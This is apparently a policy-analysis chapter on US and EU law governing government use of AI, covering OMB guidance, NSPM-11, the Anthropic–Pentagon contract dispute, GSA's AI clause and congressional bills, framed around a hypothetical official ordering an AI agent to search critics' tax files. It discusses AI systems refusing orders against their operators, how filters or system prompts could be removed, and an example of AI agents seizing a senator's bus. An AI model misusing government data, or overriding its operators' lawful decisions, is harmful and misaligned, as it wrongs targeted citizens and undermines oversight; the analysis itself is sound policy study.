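Until June 2026, a national security memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024, known as NSM-25, filled much of this gap. Its accompanying framework set minimum practices for some uses of AI and banned others. It banned tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech, and it banned removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The tracking ban came closer than anything in M-25-21 to forbidding what the tax official wants, but it would not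 have applied to an ordinary IRS system.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump replaced NSM-25 "and associated guidance" with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). "Associated guidance" almost certainly includes the framework, though the memorandum does not name it. The memorandum forbids national security agencies to use AI to censor free speech or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and it makes commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting civil liberties. It gave officials until 3 September 2026 to write a new policy for AI in national security systems. That policy should match M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate".

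The administration argues that earlier rules slowed the adoption of AI and left the armed forces dependent on single vendors. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the order gives agencies little guidance on how to protect rights in practice. The criticism is sound on surveillance, because a ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to existing law, whereas the old framework named particular uses that an official could recognise.

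One sentence in the order resembles a requirement that AI follow the law. It requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "steerable" and "controllable" and operates within applicable laws. An agency could take this as a reason to choose a model that refuses unlawful instructions. It could equally comply by using a model that obeys every instruction and ensuring that staff give only lawful ones. The definition of steerability favours the second reading because it refers to shaping a system's behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives".

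The order also requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which the armed forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This plainly rules out a vendor switching off a model during an operation. The order is less clear about refusals that the vendor trained into the model before delivery. If the government knew of such a limit and accepted it, the limit would give the vendor no new power to interfere later, but an official who wanted it removed could still argue that it prevents use.

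### Autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The current version, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, dates from January 2023. It requires that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials review certain weapons before development and again before use. It does not ban any type of weapon. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the update, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "lays out requirements" instead.

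One of those requirements is that an autonomous weapon must break off an attack or ask the operator for further input if it cannot complete the attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. This built-in refusal depends on the commander's intentions, so a weapon that followed a commander's unlawful order exactly would satisfy the requirement. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to the AI agents that took control of Senator Stephens's bus in O'Keefe and colleagues' example.

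NSPM-11 ordered a revision of the directive by the same September deadline. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that he worried a rapid update might shorten testing or limit human judgement over the use of force. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending, and no new version had appeared publicly by early October.

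Congress's legislation on military AI mostly concerns procedure. LawAI, a research institute, reports that the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Department of Defense to set up a committee on advanced AI and a standard way of assessing the models it uses. Some members of Congress also want to write parts of the department's AI policy into statute.

### The tax official's order under these rules

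The IRS is a civilian agency and its taxpayer files are not a national security system, so M-25-21 applies to the AI agent in the tax example. Whether the seven practices apply depends first on the project's stage. The IRS's real AI agent for suspected fraud cases is a pilot. Although an agent in a pilot can still open tax returns, the IRS could exempt this one from the practices by keeping the pilot small and temporary and having the chief AI officer certify it.

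If the agent is instead in full use, it fits awkwardly under OMB's definition, which describes AI whose output is the basis for a decision or action, such as a fraud score that leads to an investigation. When the official orders a search, his order is the basis and the AI agent's search is the action. The IRS would probably classify the agent by its normal work. Helping to build fraud cases comes close to two items on OMB's list, detecting fraud against government services and identifying criminal suspects, but the IRS could reply that its employees make the judgments.

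If the IRS did treat the agent as high-impact, the practices would help somewhat. An impact assessment would have to cover taxpayers' privacy, and a careful author might consider misuse by a senior official. Testing is less likely to cover such misuse, because OMB asks for tests that reflect expected outcomes and few agencies expect their leaders to commit crimes. Monitoring could reveal the search, but only after the agent had opened the files. Human oversight would not help if the official giving the order were also the overseer. The appeal process would not help the twelve critics, since nobody would tell them there was a decision to appeal.

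The fail-safe requirement comes closest to a duty to build in refusal, but OMB lets the agency choose how to meet it. The IRS could use a case-number filter, which would stop the official unless he invented a case, or an off switch, which would not stop him. Removing the filter later would probably count as a "significant modification" and require the IRS to reassess the system, but M-25-21 would not forbid it.

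OMB's rules don't prevent an agency from building an AI agent that refuses unlawful orders, but they suggest that the agent should tell someone when it refuses. OMB's discussion of risk includes cases where an AI system "silently declines to take an action". A benefits system that quietly ignored valid claims, for example, would do serious harm.

The critics could not enforce any of this directly. OMB says in a footnote that M-25-21 "does not create rights or obligations for the public", and NSPM-11 ends with a similar disclaimer. But a person who challenges a final agency decision under the Administrative Procedure Act could point to a skipped impact assessment as evidence that the decision was arbitrary, though a court need not agree. A group could also sue an agency for failing to publish an inventory, because a statute requires one, but the group would first have to show that the missing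 information had harmed it.

FedScoop reports that Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, used a government records request to obtain documents showing that DHS had been working on its surveillance system with another contractor since at least 2020. The twelve critics could file a request too, but they would need some reason to suspect a search. They would learn from the IRS's public inventory only that the agency has an AI agent that works with tax files.

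## Do government contracts allow an AI to refuse?

OMB's rules allow an agency to buy an AI agent that refuses unlawful orders, but the agency's contract with the vendor can restrict refusals. Since early 2026 the Defense Department has insisted on any-lawful-use clauses, which let the government use an AI system for any lawful purpose, regardless of the vendor's policies. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for much of the federal government, proposed a similar term in March 2026 and later dropped it. An any-lawful-use clause does not require an AI system to carry out an unlawful order, but the government and the vendor may disagree about which orders are unlawful, and the government's view usually prevails until a court or appeals board rules.

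### Two uses that Anthropic would not permit

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, and the department was using Claude on classified networks. The company would not permit Claude to be used for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days. In February he gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept the language.

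Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused the day before the deadline. He argued that surveillance law had not caught up with the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital for defence, but said that current models were too unreliable to run them. He added that, to the company's knowledge, the two exceptions had not delayed any military mission.

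The department replied that it did not want to do either. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement. It wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. Hegseth later accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over the armed forces.

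Both sides had a serious point. Congress and the courts set limits on the armed forces, and voters can remove the politicians responsible, whereas nobody elects an AI company. A commander also needs to know before an operation whether a tool will work. But Parnell's assurance did not address Amodei's argument about purchased data, because that kind of surveillance may well be legal, and an any-lawful-use clause would then permit it, whatever the department intends now.

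The dispute was therefore mainly about lawful uses. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, Anthropic wanted to prohibit certain uses even where they were lawful. A law-following AI would refuse only what the law already forbids, so the department could, in principle, have accepted one without giving up any lawful operation.

### The designation and the lawsuits

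On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that relied on it. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a "supply-chain risk", and the department confirmed this in writing the following week. The designation lets the department exclude a company from its contracts and bar other contractors from using the company's products in their work for the department. The underlying laws mainly address sabotage and spying through technology the government buys.

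Anthropic sued on 9 March. It had to bring two cases because the department had relied on two statutes, and challenges under one of them must go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. It filed the other case in a federal trial court in San Francisco.

In court, the government argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the armed forces had crossed one of its limits. Anthropic answered that once Claude was running on the government's closed networks, the company could not see the requests, switch the model off or update it without the government's help. If this is right, the government had little reason to fear sudden interference, though Claude could still refuse a task because of its training.

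On 26 March the San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked both the President's order and the designation before her. She accepted that the department could stop using Claude and buy from someone else. But she found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for publicly criticising its position, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". She also found that the department had probably exceeded its powers under the statute and denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond.

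On 8 April 2026, the Washington appeals court declined to suspend the other designation and scheduled a hearing for May. It accepted that Anthropic would probably be harmed, but gave more weight to the risk of judges managing how the Defense Department obtains AI during an armed conflict. Anthropic could therefore work with civilian agencies that month but was still shut out of Defense Department contracts.

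Both rulings were provisional, and neither depended on whether a vendor breaks a contract when its model refuses an order. But they show that a vendor who insists on limits may lose far more than the disputed contract, even if a court later finds that the government acted unlawfully. The dispute also prompted several bills in Congress.

### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's deadline and published some of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The agreement allows the department to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", but bars it from using them to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI added a term barring intentional use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including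 through purchased personal data.

OpenAI's weapons term is weaker than Anthropic's because it depends on other rules to require human control. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not ban any type of weapon, so there may be cases in which no rule requires that control. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. That protection does not fill gaps that already existed when the contract was signed.

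OpenAI also relies partly on technical control. It said it would run the models only on cloud servers, keep full discretion over its safety systems and involve employees with security clearances. On this account, a vendor can accept an any-lawful-use clause and still supply a model that refuses some requests. The arrangement works only while the vendor hosts the model. OpenAI published only extracts of the contract, so outsiders cannot check how the any-lawful-use clause and OpenAI's discretion over its safety systems would apply together in a dispute.

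Google reportedly accepted less control. According to The Information, a technology news site, its April 2026 agreement allows its AI to be used on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The contract states that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no veto over lawful operations. It also reportedly requires Google to help adjust the system's safety settings and filters when the government asks. If so, the government could have Google remove the system's legal limits without holding the model's weights itself.

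### GSA's March draft

GSA published its first draft clause for AI contracts on 6 March 2026, a week after the Anthropic deadline. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) noted that this was one of the conditions Anthropic had opposed. The draft also required that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or of the company operating the AI.

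The draft added that this did not require anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights. A vendor could therefore have kept the refusals that came from training, which are the hardest limits for outsiders to inspect. But it would have had to change any filter or system prompt that blocked requests under company policy, and those are the limits outsiders can read most easily.

The vendor's standard terms would not have helped. Government contracts contain an order of precedence, which determines which document prevails when two conflict. In the version set out in Koses (2026), *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, the description of the goods and services comes first and the vendor's commercial agreements come third. GSA's draft placed the new clause in the first category, so it would have prevailed over those agreements. Baker Botts'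 *GSA's New AI Clause* concluded that the draft overrode vendors' safety policies. It gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have to answer for its AI supplier's compliance, even though it had accepted that supplier's terms online and could not negotiate them.

However, one provision let an agency and a vendor agree to revise the licence and the rule on refusals for a particular order. An agency that wanted an agent with strict legal limits could still have bought one if its contracting officer, the official who signs and manages its contracts, agreed.

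### What survived in the final clause

GSA dropped both provisions in its second draft, published on 17 June. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), the new licence covered only the purposes and work described in the contract, and only the product's commercially available features. Under the second limit, if a vendor's commercial model declines certain requests, the agency would have no claim to a special version that answers them.

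GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. Neither the any-lawful-use licence nor the ban on refusals appears to have returned. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) mentions only "a license to use the LLM" (large language model), and detailed accounts by FedScoop and MeriTalk mention neither provision. An agency could still write either one into its own order, since the clause does not appear to forbid it.

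| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's licence | Any lawful government purpose | Purposes and work described in the contract | A licence to use the model, with no reported any-lawful-use term |
| Refusals under vendor policy | Forbidden, but no duty to retrain | Ban removed | No reported ban |
| Conflict with the vendor's terms | Clause prevails | Clause prevails | Clause prevails |
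| Suspension by the government | Until performance issues are resolved | Until performance issues are resolved | At any time |

The clause covers purchases under GSA's rules in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of the model. It would apply to the tax agency's AI agent if the IRS bought the agent through GSA, but not to a free model that the IRS downloaded without a contract. The clause is a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's published regulation. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describes it as essentially policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking.

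The clause still overrides vendors' commercial agreements, but only where the two conflict (Mondaq, 2026). The clause apparently no longer regulates refusals, so a vendor's ban on illegal use should remain valid.

Vendors must also tell the government about changes to a model. According to FedScoop, they have seven days to report certain changes, including any that materially "decreases safety guardrails or behavioral constraints". Legal 500 reports that they must give 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a model. These notices might help expose a vendor's removal of legal limits, but they go only to the government. The reported notice rules would not require an agency to tell anyone if it rewrote the system prompt itself.

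The audit trail has a similar weakness. An AI agent must make a summary of the steps it records available to users and through an administrative log, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The log might show that the tax agency's AI agent had opened twelve files without a case number, but only the agency would hold the log. The vendor might never see the order. Under the March draft's "eyes off" procedures, vendors' staff could look at government data only when strictly necessary, and the final clause still restricts access. These rules protect taxpayers' privacy, but they also make a vendor's employee unlikely to notice the order in time, so any refusal has to come from the system itself.

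The right to suspend use "at any time" lets the agency stop using an AI agent that refuses, without having to show that the refusal broke the contract. This right adds less than it appears to, because the government can normally end a commercial contract for its own convenience anyway. Still, a vendor has a commercial reason to avoid refusals, even correct ones, that annoy its customer.

GSA has softened another part of the clause. The June draft required vendors to ensure that their models were politically neutral, and Jenner & Block warned that built-in safety policies could cause problems under that rule. GSA replaced the rule with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, but kept a right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomes the change but thinks an official could still "attempt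 to force the hand of a vendor" (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). A model that declined to search for the government's critics could draw a complaint about ideological content, although a refusal based on tax secrecy has nothing to do with ideology.

### Is refusing an unlawful order a "discretionary policy"?

The wording of the March draft still matters because other agencies could adopt it and any-lawful-use clauses raise the same problem. The draft did not define "discretionary policies". Holland & Knight (2026) read the phrase to mean a contractor's own corporate policies. Anthropic's two exceptions clearly fit that description, since no law requires a company to withhold its model from lawful surveillance. It is less clear how the phrase applies to a model that refuses to help with a crime.

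A vendor could argue that obeying the law is not discretionary. The licence covered only lawful purposes, so the government never bought the right to search its critics' tax returns. The same draft also directed contractors to improve how they detect and reduce "illegal or prohibited content" in their systems, which would make little sense if those systems had to answer unlawful requests. A vendor hosting the tax agency's agent could also argue that refusing protects its own staff, because the criminal ban on inspecting returns without authority covers contractors who handle returns for the IRS.

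A government lawyer could answer that section 6103 forbids the official to obtain the returns for this purpose but does not require anyone to build a model that checks whether he may have them. The vendor chose to add that check and chose how strict to make it. On this view, the refusal follows from a discretionary policy, even though the conduct it prevents is illegal.

The vendor has the better argument when the order is clearly unlawful, because a contract for lawful use cannot sensibly require help with a felony. The government's argument is stronger when the system cannot tell the official from a revenue agent with an open case. A filter that blocked the revenue agent too would obstruct lawful work because of a rule the vendor designed, which the March draft was meant to prevent.

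A statute requiring vendors to build in refusal would settle much of this question, because vendors have no discretion over a policy that the law requires. Vendors and agencies could still disagree about whether a particular refusal went further than the statute required.

### Who decides what is lawful?

A contract clause that refers to "lawful" use does not establish whose judgement counts while the parties disagree, but the ordinary rules for government contracts largely do. If a vendor and an agency cannot settle a dispute, the contracting officer makes the first formal decision. The vendor can appeal to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims, which may take months or years. Under the standard terms for commercial products, the vendor must keep performing the contract in the meantime. A vendor that is sure of its legal position can still refuse, but it risks losing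 the contract if the judges disagree.

This gives the tax official limited help, because to complain that the AI agent had broken the contract, he would have to tell the contracting officer what he had asked it to do. He would do better to ask for the case-number filter to be switched off on the grounds that it was slowing down his staff. The final clause does not appear to prevent that request, or to stop the agency from ordering a customised version of the model without the limit. MeriTalk reports that the government owns customised work created specifically for it.

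An any-lawful-use clause matters more for programmes that the government's lawyers have approved. After 2006 the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, with repeated approval from a secret court. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held in *ACLU v. Clapper* that the statute the government relied on had never authorised the programme. An AI system that accepted the government's interpretation would have processed the records for years. If it had followed its developer's interpretation instead, it might have been right to refuse, but it would have gone against the decisions of the judges then responsible for the question.

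The government has good reason not to let a vendor alone decide what is lawful, particularly in secret work, where the vendor knows few of the facts. But if the agency alone decides, the clause provides no check when the agency is wrong. The two sides would have less to argue about if the contract named specific acts the system must refuse, such as opening a tax return without a case number or a recorded legal authority.

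## What would bills in Congress and state laws make binding?

If a statute listed the acts that a model must refuse, an agency and its vendor could not change the list by agreement, as they can with a contract clause. After the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, three Democratic senators introduced bills that would write some limits on military AI into law. Congress had enacted none of them by mid-November 2026, although similar provisions may survive in the annual defence bill. Some states already have laws on their own agencies' use of AI.

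### Three Senate bills on military AI

Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, introduced in March, is the shortest of these bills. It would forbid the Defense Department to use AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, or to kill with autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". It would also forbid the department to use AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis". That ban would apply wherever the data came from, including the purchased records that worried Anthropic's chief executive.

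Slotkin's bill would also require other AI in autonomous weapons to comply with the Pentagon's directive on the subject, "dated January 25, 2023". Because the bill specifies that version, the department could not loosen the requirement by rewriting the directive, as President Trump ordered it to do in June.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* goes further. It would ban developing, buying or using autonomous weapons, with exceptions such as supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against incoming attacks. Any other autonomous weapon would need a joint resolution of Congress that names the weapon and its mission, and the approval would lapse after three years. The bill would also bar AI from choosing nuclear targets.

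Gillibrand's bill would also bar the department from using AI in six ways against Americans in the United States, including mapping their associations, giving them threat scores and compiling dossiers on them. It makes an exception for activity that federal law expressly authorises and that has a lawful, documented basis. The wording leaves unclear whether this exception covers all six uses or only the last, selecting someone for investigation.

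Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, sets design rules for weapons and limits all the department's AI. It forbids any use of AI that violates the Constitution, federal law, the law of armed conflict or a treaty. It also bans particular uses, such as inferring someone's religion or political identity, and tracking a person's location in the United States without a court order or other legal authority.

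| | Slotkin | Gillibrand | Schiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Defense Department | Defense Department; developers of its most important models must report incidents | Defense Department; other agencies when they use AI systems or data it shares |
| Waivers and exceptions | The defence secretary can personally waive the weapons ban for a year at a time | Congress can approve more weapons; exceptions for cyber defence, specific threats and consent | No waiver; exceptions for cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapons |
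| Records and reports | Notice to Congress within five days of each waiver | Logs of high-consequence uses; incident reports to the department and Congress | Records of targeting data and operators' actions; reports to Congress twice a year |
| Whistleblowers | No new rule | No new rule | The defence secretary must update protections and allow anonymous complaints |
| Remedy for a breach | None of its own | None of its own | The department must stop using weapons it cannot certify as compliant |

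To waive the weapons ban under Slotkin's bill, the defence secretary would have to certify that the weapon departs from its commander's intent no more often than trained human operators do. A weapon that reliably carried out an unlawful order would meet this standard, as it would under the Pentagon's directive.

### A search for critics at the Pentagon

These bills would not apply to the tax official unless the IRS was using something the Defense Department had shared with it. Suppose instead that a senior Pentagon official tells an AI agent to compile dossiers on the same twelve critics, using location records the department has bought.

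Slotkin's bill clearly forbids this, because the official has no individual legal basis and the bill never allows AI monitoring aimed solely at protected speech. Gillibrand's ban on dossiers also covers it. The official might claim that the critics endangered military personnel, but the exception for such danger requires a "specific, credible, and articulable threat".

Schiff's bill also seems to forbid it, but Section 10 exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" from all the bans. The bill never defines that phrase, and an AI agent that searches records by itself fits it. Read literally, the surveillance bans would therefore apply to a simple analysis program but not to an agent, which Schiff is very unlikely to have intended. A court might read the exception more narrowly, but it would be safer for Congress to limit it to the weapons rules.

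Even where a ban clearly applies, the agent could still compile the dossiers if the official ordered it to. The ban would mainly help the people around him refuse. A civilian technician who refused could say that the order violated a statute, and existing law already protects civil servants who refuse on that ground. A soldier's legal position would be less certain, because none of the three bills makes a breach a crime.

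The critics would gain little, because the bills do not give them a right to sue. They could try to sue under general law, but they would first have to show that the department had watched them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists could not challenge a surveillance law because they could not prove that the government was intercepting their communications or was about to.

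A secret search would therefore probably come to light only if someone inside the department reported it. The HALO Act requires the defence secretary to make such reporting easier for everyone who develops, tests or uses military AI. But it withholds confidentiality from "significant misconduct, including violations of law". This exception makes sense if it refers to the whistleblower's own misconduct, but if it refers to the misconduct being reported, employees would lose confidentiality in the cases where they need it most.

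### How far the bills reach into the AI's design

One provision of the HALO Act comes close to requiring a law-following AI. The department would have to design its AI-enabled weapons to obtain an independent review by a designated commander before "taking actions contravening applicable law". To comply, a weapon would need to detect when its next action would be illegal and then wait for the commander's review.

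However, waiting for review is a weaker safeguard than refusing. The provision does not specify what the weapon should do if the commander approves the illegal action, although that approval would violate the bill's ban on unlawful use. The designated commander is the highest-ranking officer with authority over the weapon, so the review might go to the person who gave the order.

Like the Pentagon's directive, Schiff's bill exempts autonomous cyber capabilities, so the provision would not have saved Senator Stephens in O'Keefe and colleagues' example. Gillibrand's bill does cover cyber operations that are likely to affect outside systems. Before the department used AI for them, an official of at least under-secretary rank would have to confirm in writing that the department had tested the system, completed a legal review and set up logs. This is a pre-deployment gate, a rule that keeps an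 AI system out of use until it passes a set test. The official would approve the system rather than each mission, so President Palmer could still have given her order once the agents were in service.

Both bills also cover changes made to a system after approval. Schiff's requires weapons that need a review to get a new one when a change makes their algorithms materially different. Gillibrand's requires contractors to report any "unauthorized alteration" of system prompts or safety filters within 72 hours, and the department must then tell Congress within seven days. This would help against hackers, but if a department official ordered a filter removed, the contractor could reasonably regard the change as authorised and report nothing.

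A newer House bill, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act*, also relies on human control. Two Democrats and a Republican introduced it in July. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), it would require human oversight or approval whenever an AI-enabled weapon intentionally kills. For the first five years, commanders would also have to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. This check could expose a mistaken target but would not stop a commander who knew the target was unlawful.

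### Protecting vendors that set limits

Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment to the Defense Production Act, which gives the President powers over industry for national defence. Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026) describes the amendment as a ban on federal agencies retaliating against AI vendors. Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026) reports that it would have barred agencies from blacklisting firms that refuse to deploy high-risk products where they could harm Americans. The House Financial Services Committee rejected it by 25 votes to 16 on 4 March, less than a week after the President told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

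The amendment would have made it safer for vendors to supply AI systems that refuse some requests, though it would not have required any system to refuse. The Anthropic dispute gave vendors a reason not to supply such systems. Courts may also protect vendors, as the San Francisco judge did for Anthropic, but only after a lawsuit that many smaller companies could not afford.

### What became of the proposals

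These proposals have their best chance of becoming law through the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes every year to set defence policy. Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) reports that Gillibrand had no co-sponsors and planned to offer parts of her bill as amendments to the act. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* reports that Slotkin expected the Senate's draft of the act to include her bill from the start.

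The Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on military AI into the draft it approved in June, with the agreement of its Republican majority. But Liang (2026) explains in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the text mostly follows a separate bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. It would ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from choosing nuclear targets. Weapons would need a way for humans to intervene, fail-safes and records of how they select targets. They would also have to comply with international law, the rules of engagement and the department's own policy.

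The committee's draft would also ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Liang finds the draft's protections less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals.

The House version, passed on 22 July, would mainly require the Pentagon to update its own directive. It would also create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. On 14 July, Senate Democrats blocked debate on the committee's draft because of the war with Iran and the level of spending, so the full Senate never voted on the AI rules.

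Congressional staff began merging the two texts in September anyway. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that the senior members of both committees would meet the following week, and that neither chamber was likely to vote before December. Its list of major disputes does not include AI, which could mean that the Senate's rules will pass with little debate or that negotiators will readily drop them.

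Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. They would do so in a friendlier Congress, because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Those majorities fall well short of the two thirds needed to override a veto.

### State laws on state agencies

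States can regulate their own agencies without Congress. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids state and local agencies to use AI for social scoring, or rating people by their behaviour or personal characteristics in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. Agencies also may not use AI to identify people from biometric data, such as images gathered online, without consent if this would infringe those people's rights. They must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

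One section of TRAIGA applies to building AI as well as using it, and prohibits anyone from developing or deploying an AI system with the sole intent of infringing constitutional rights. The words "sole intent" make this rule narrow. A general-purpose agent that would obey any order, lawful or not, has many other purposes, so a developer could sell one to a Texas agency without violating the section. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and he must first give the offender 60 days to fix the problem.

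New York's Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act (LOADinG Act), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024, originally barred state agencies from using automated systems in decisions about benefits and rights without continuing human review. It also required agencies to stop using a system if an assessment found it to be biased. Amendments in early 2025 removed most of these restrictions. The Act now mainly requires agencies to disclose the automated tools they use in employment decisions, requires the state's technology office to keep an inventory of AI, and protects public employees from being displaced by AI.

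New York's retreat shows that a statute can be weakened as quickly as guidance, but the legislature had to amend it openly. A federal law could also override state AI laws. But the main House proposal deals with large AI developers, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the proposal's sponsors are rewriting it so that stronger state laws would survive. In his December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, President Trump also told his advisers not to seek limits on states' own purchase and use of AI. A state buying an AI agent for its tax agency could therefore probably still require the agent to refuse unlawful searches.

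The table below sorts all these measures by the three kinds of requirement.

| Measure | Duty of lawful use | Ban on particular uses | Requirement on the AI's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin's bill | No | Yes | Only through the 2023 weapons directive |
| Gillibrand's bill | No | Yes | Permitted weapons must stop or ask when they cannot stay within set limits |
| Schiff's bill | Yes | Yes | Weapons must seek review before an illegal action |
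| *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act* | No | Lethal use without human oversight | None reported |
| Liccardo amendment | No | No | None; protects vendors that choose limits |
| Senate defence bill | Yes, for weapons | Yes | Weapons need fail-safes and human control |
| House defence bill | No | No | None; asks the Pentagon for new policy |
| Texas's TRAIGA | No | Yes | No system built solely to violate constitutional rights |
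| New York's LOADinG Act, as amended | No | No | None |

None of them requires an AI agent in an office to refuse an unlawful order.

### Is a statute worth having?

Supporters' best argument is that the executive branch can change its own policies at any time. During 2026 the administration replaced the national security memorandum on AI, ordered a rewrite of the weapons directive and demanded any-lawful-use clauses, all without a vote in Congress. Slotkin told Pentagon officials at a hearing that there was "really no law" to guide them and blamed both parties in Congress, according to Newswav. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) likewise recommends putting the limits in the defence bill.

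The Pentagon told Anthropic that existing rules already forbid these uses, which is also an argument against the bills. If the Pentagon is right, a ban would place few new limits on it. But the bills also cover tracking people through purchased data, so existing law does not make them redundant.

Republicans worry more about falling behind. Representative Rob Wittman, a member of the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS for *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry* that the country "cannot afford to fall behind" while its adversaries adopt AI quickly. He was speaking about military AI in general, not these bills. The concern is strongest as an objection to Gillibrand's approach to weapons, because a commander who needed a new kind of autonomous weapon during a war would have to wait for Congress to vote. Slotkin's waiver largely avoids this problem, but it lets the defence secretary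 suspend the rule. The concern is much weaker as an objection to a ban on compiling dossiers about critics at home.

Statutes also become outdated when technology changes fast. Slotkin's reference to the 2023 directive would protect that text from being weakened, but it could also keep the Pentagon from improving it. Laws on military AI are easier to update than most, because Congress passes a defence bill every year and can correct earlier mistakes in it. The Pentagon, by comparison, took more than ten years to update its first directive on autonomous weapons.

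## What does European Union law forbid governments to do with AI?

The European Union already limits government AI by statute, as the American bills propose to do. Regulation 2024/1689, usually called the AI Act, binds police forces, benefits offices and courts but not the armed forces, which is nearly the opposite of what the Senate bills cover. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a second law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke marks the changes in its annotated copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

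The Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A tax agency that buys an AI agent to use is a deployer, and if it builds the agent itself, it is also a provider.

### What Article 5 bans

Article 5 bans practices the EU considers unacceptable, and most of the bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Whether a ban covers a particular system depends on the facts of the case. The European Commission has published guidelines, but they are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

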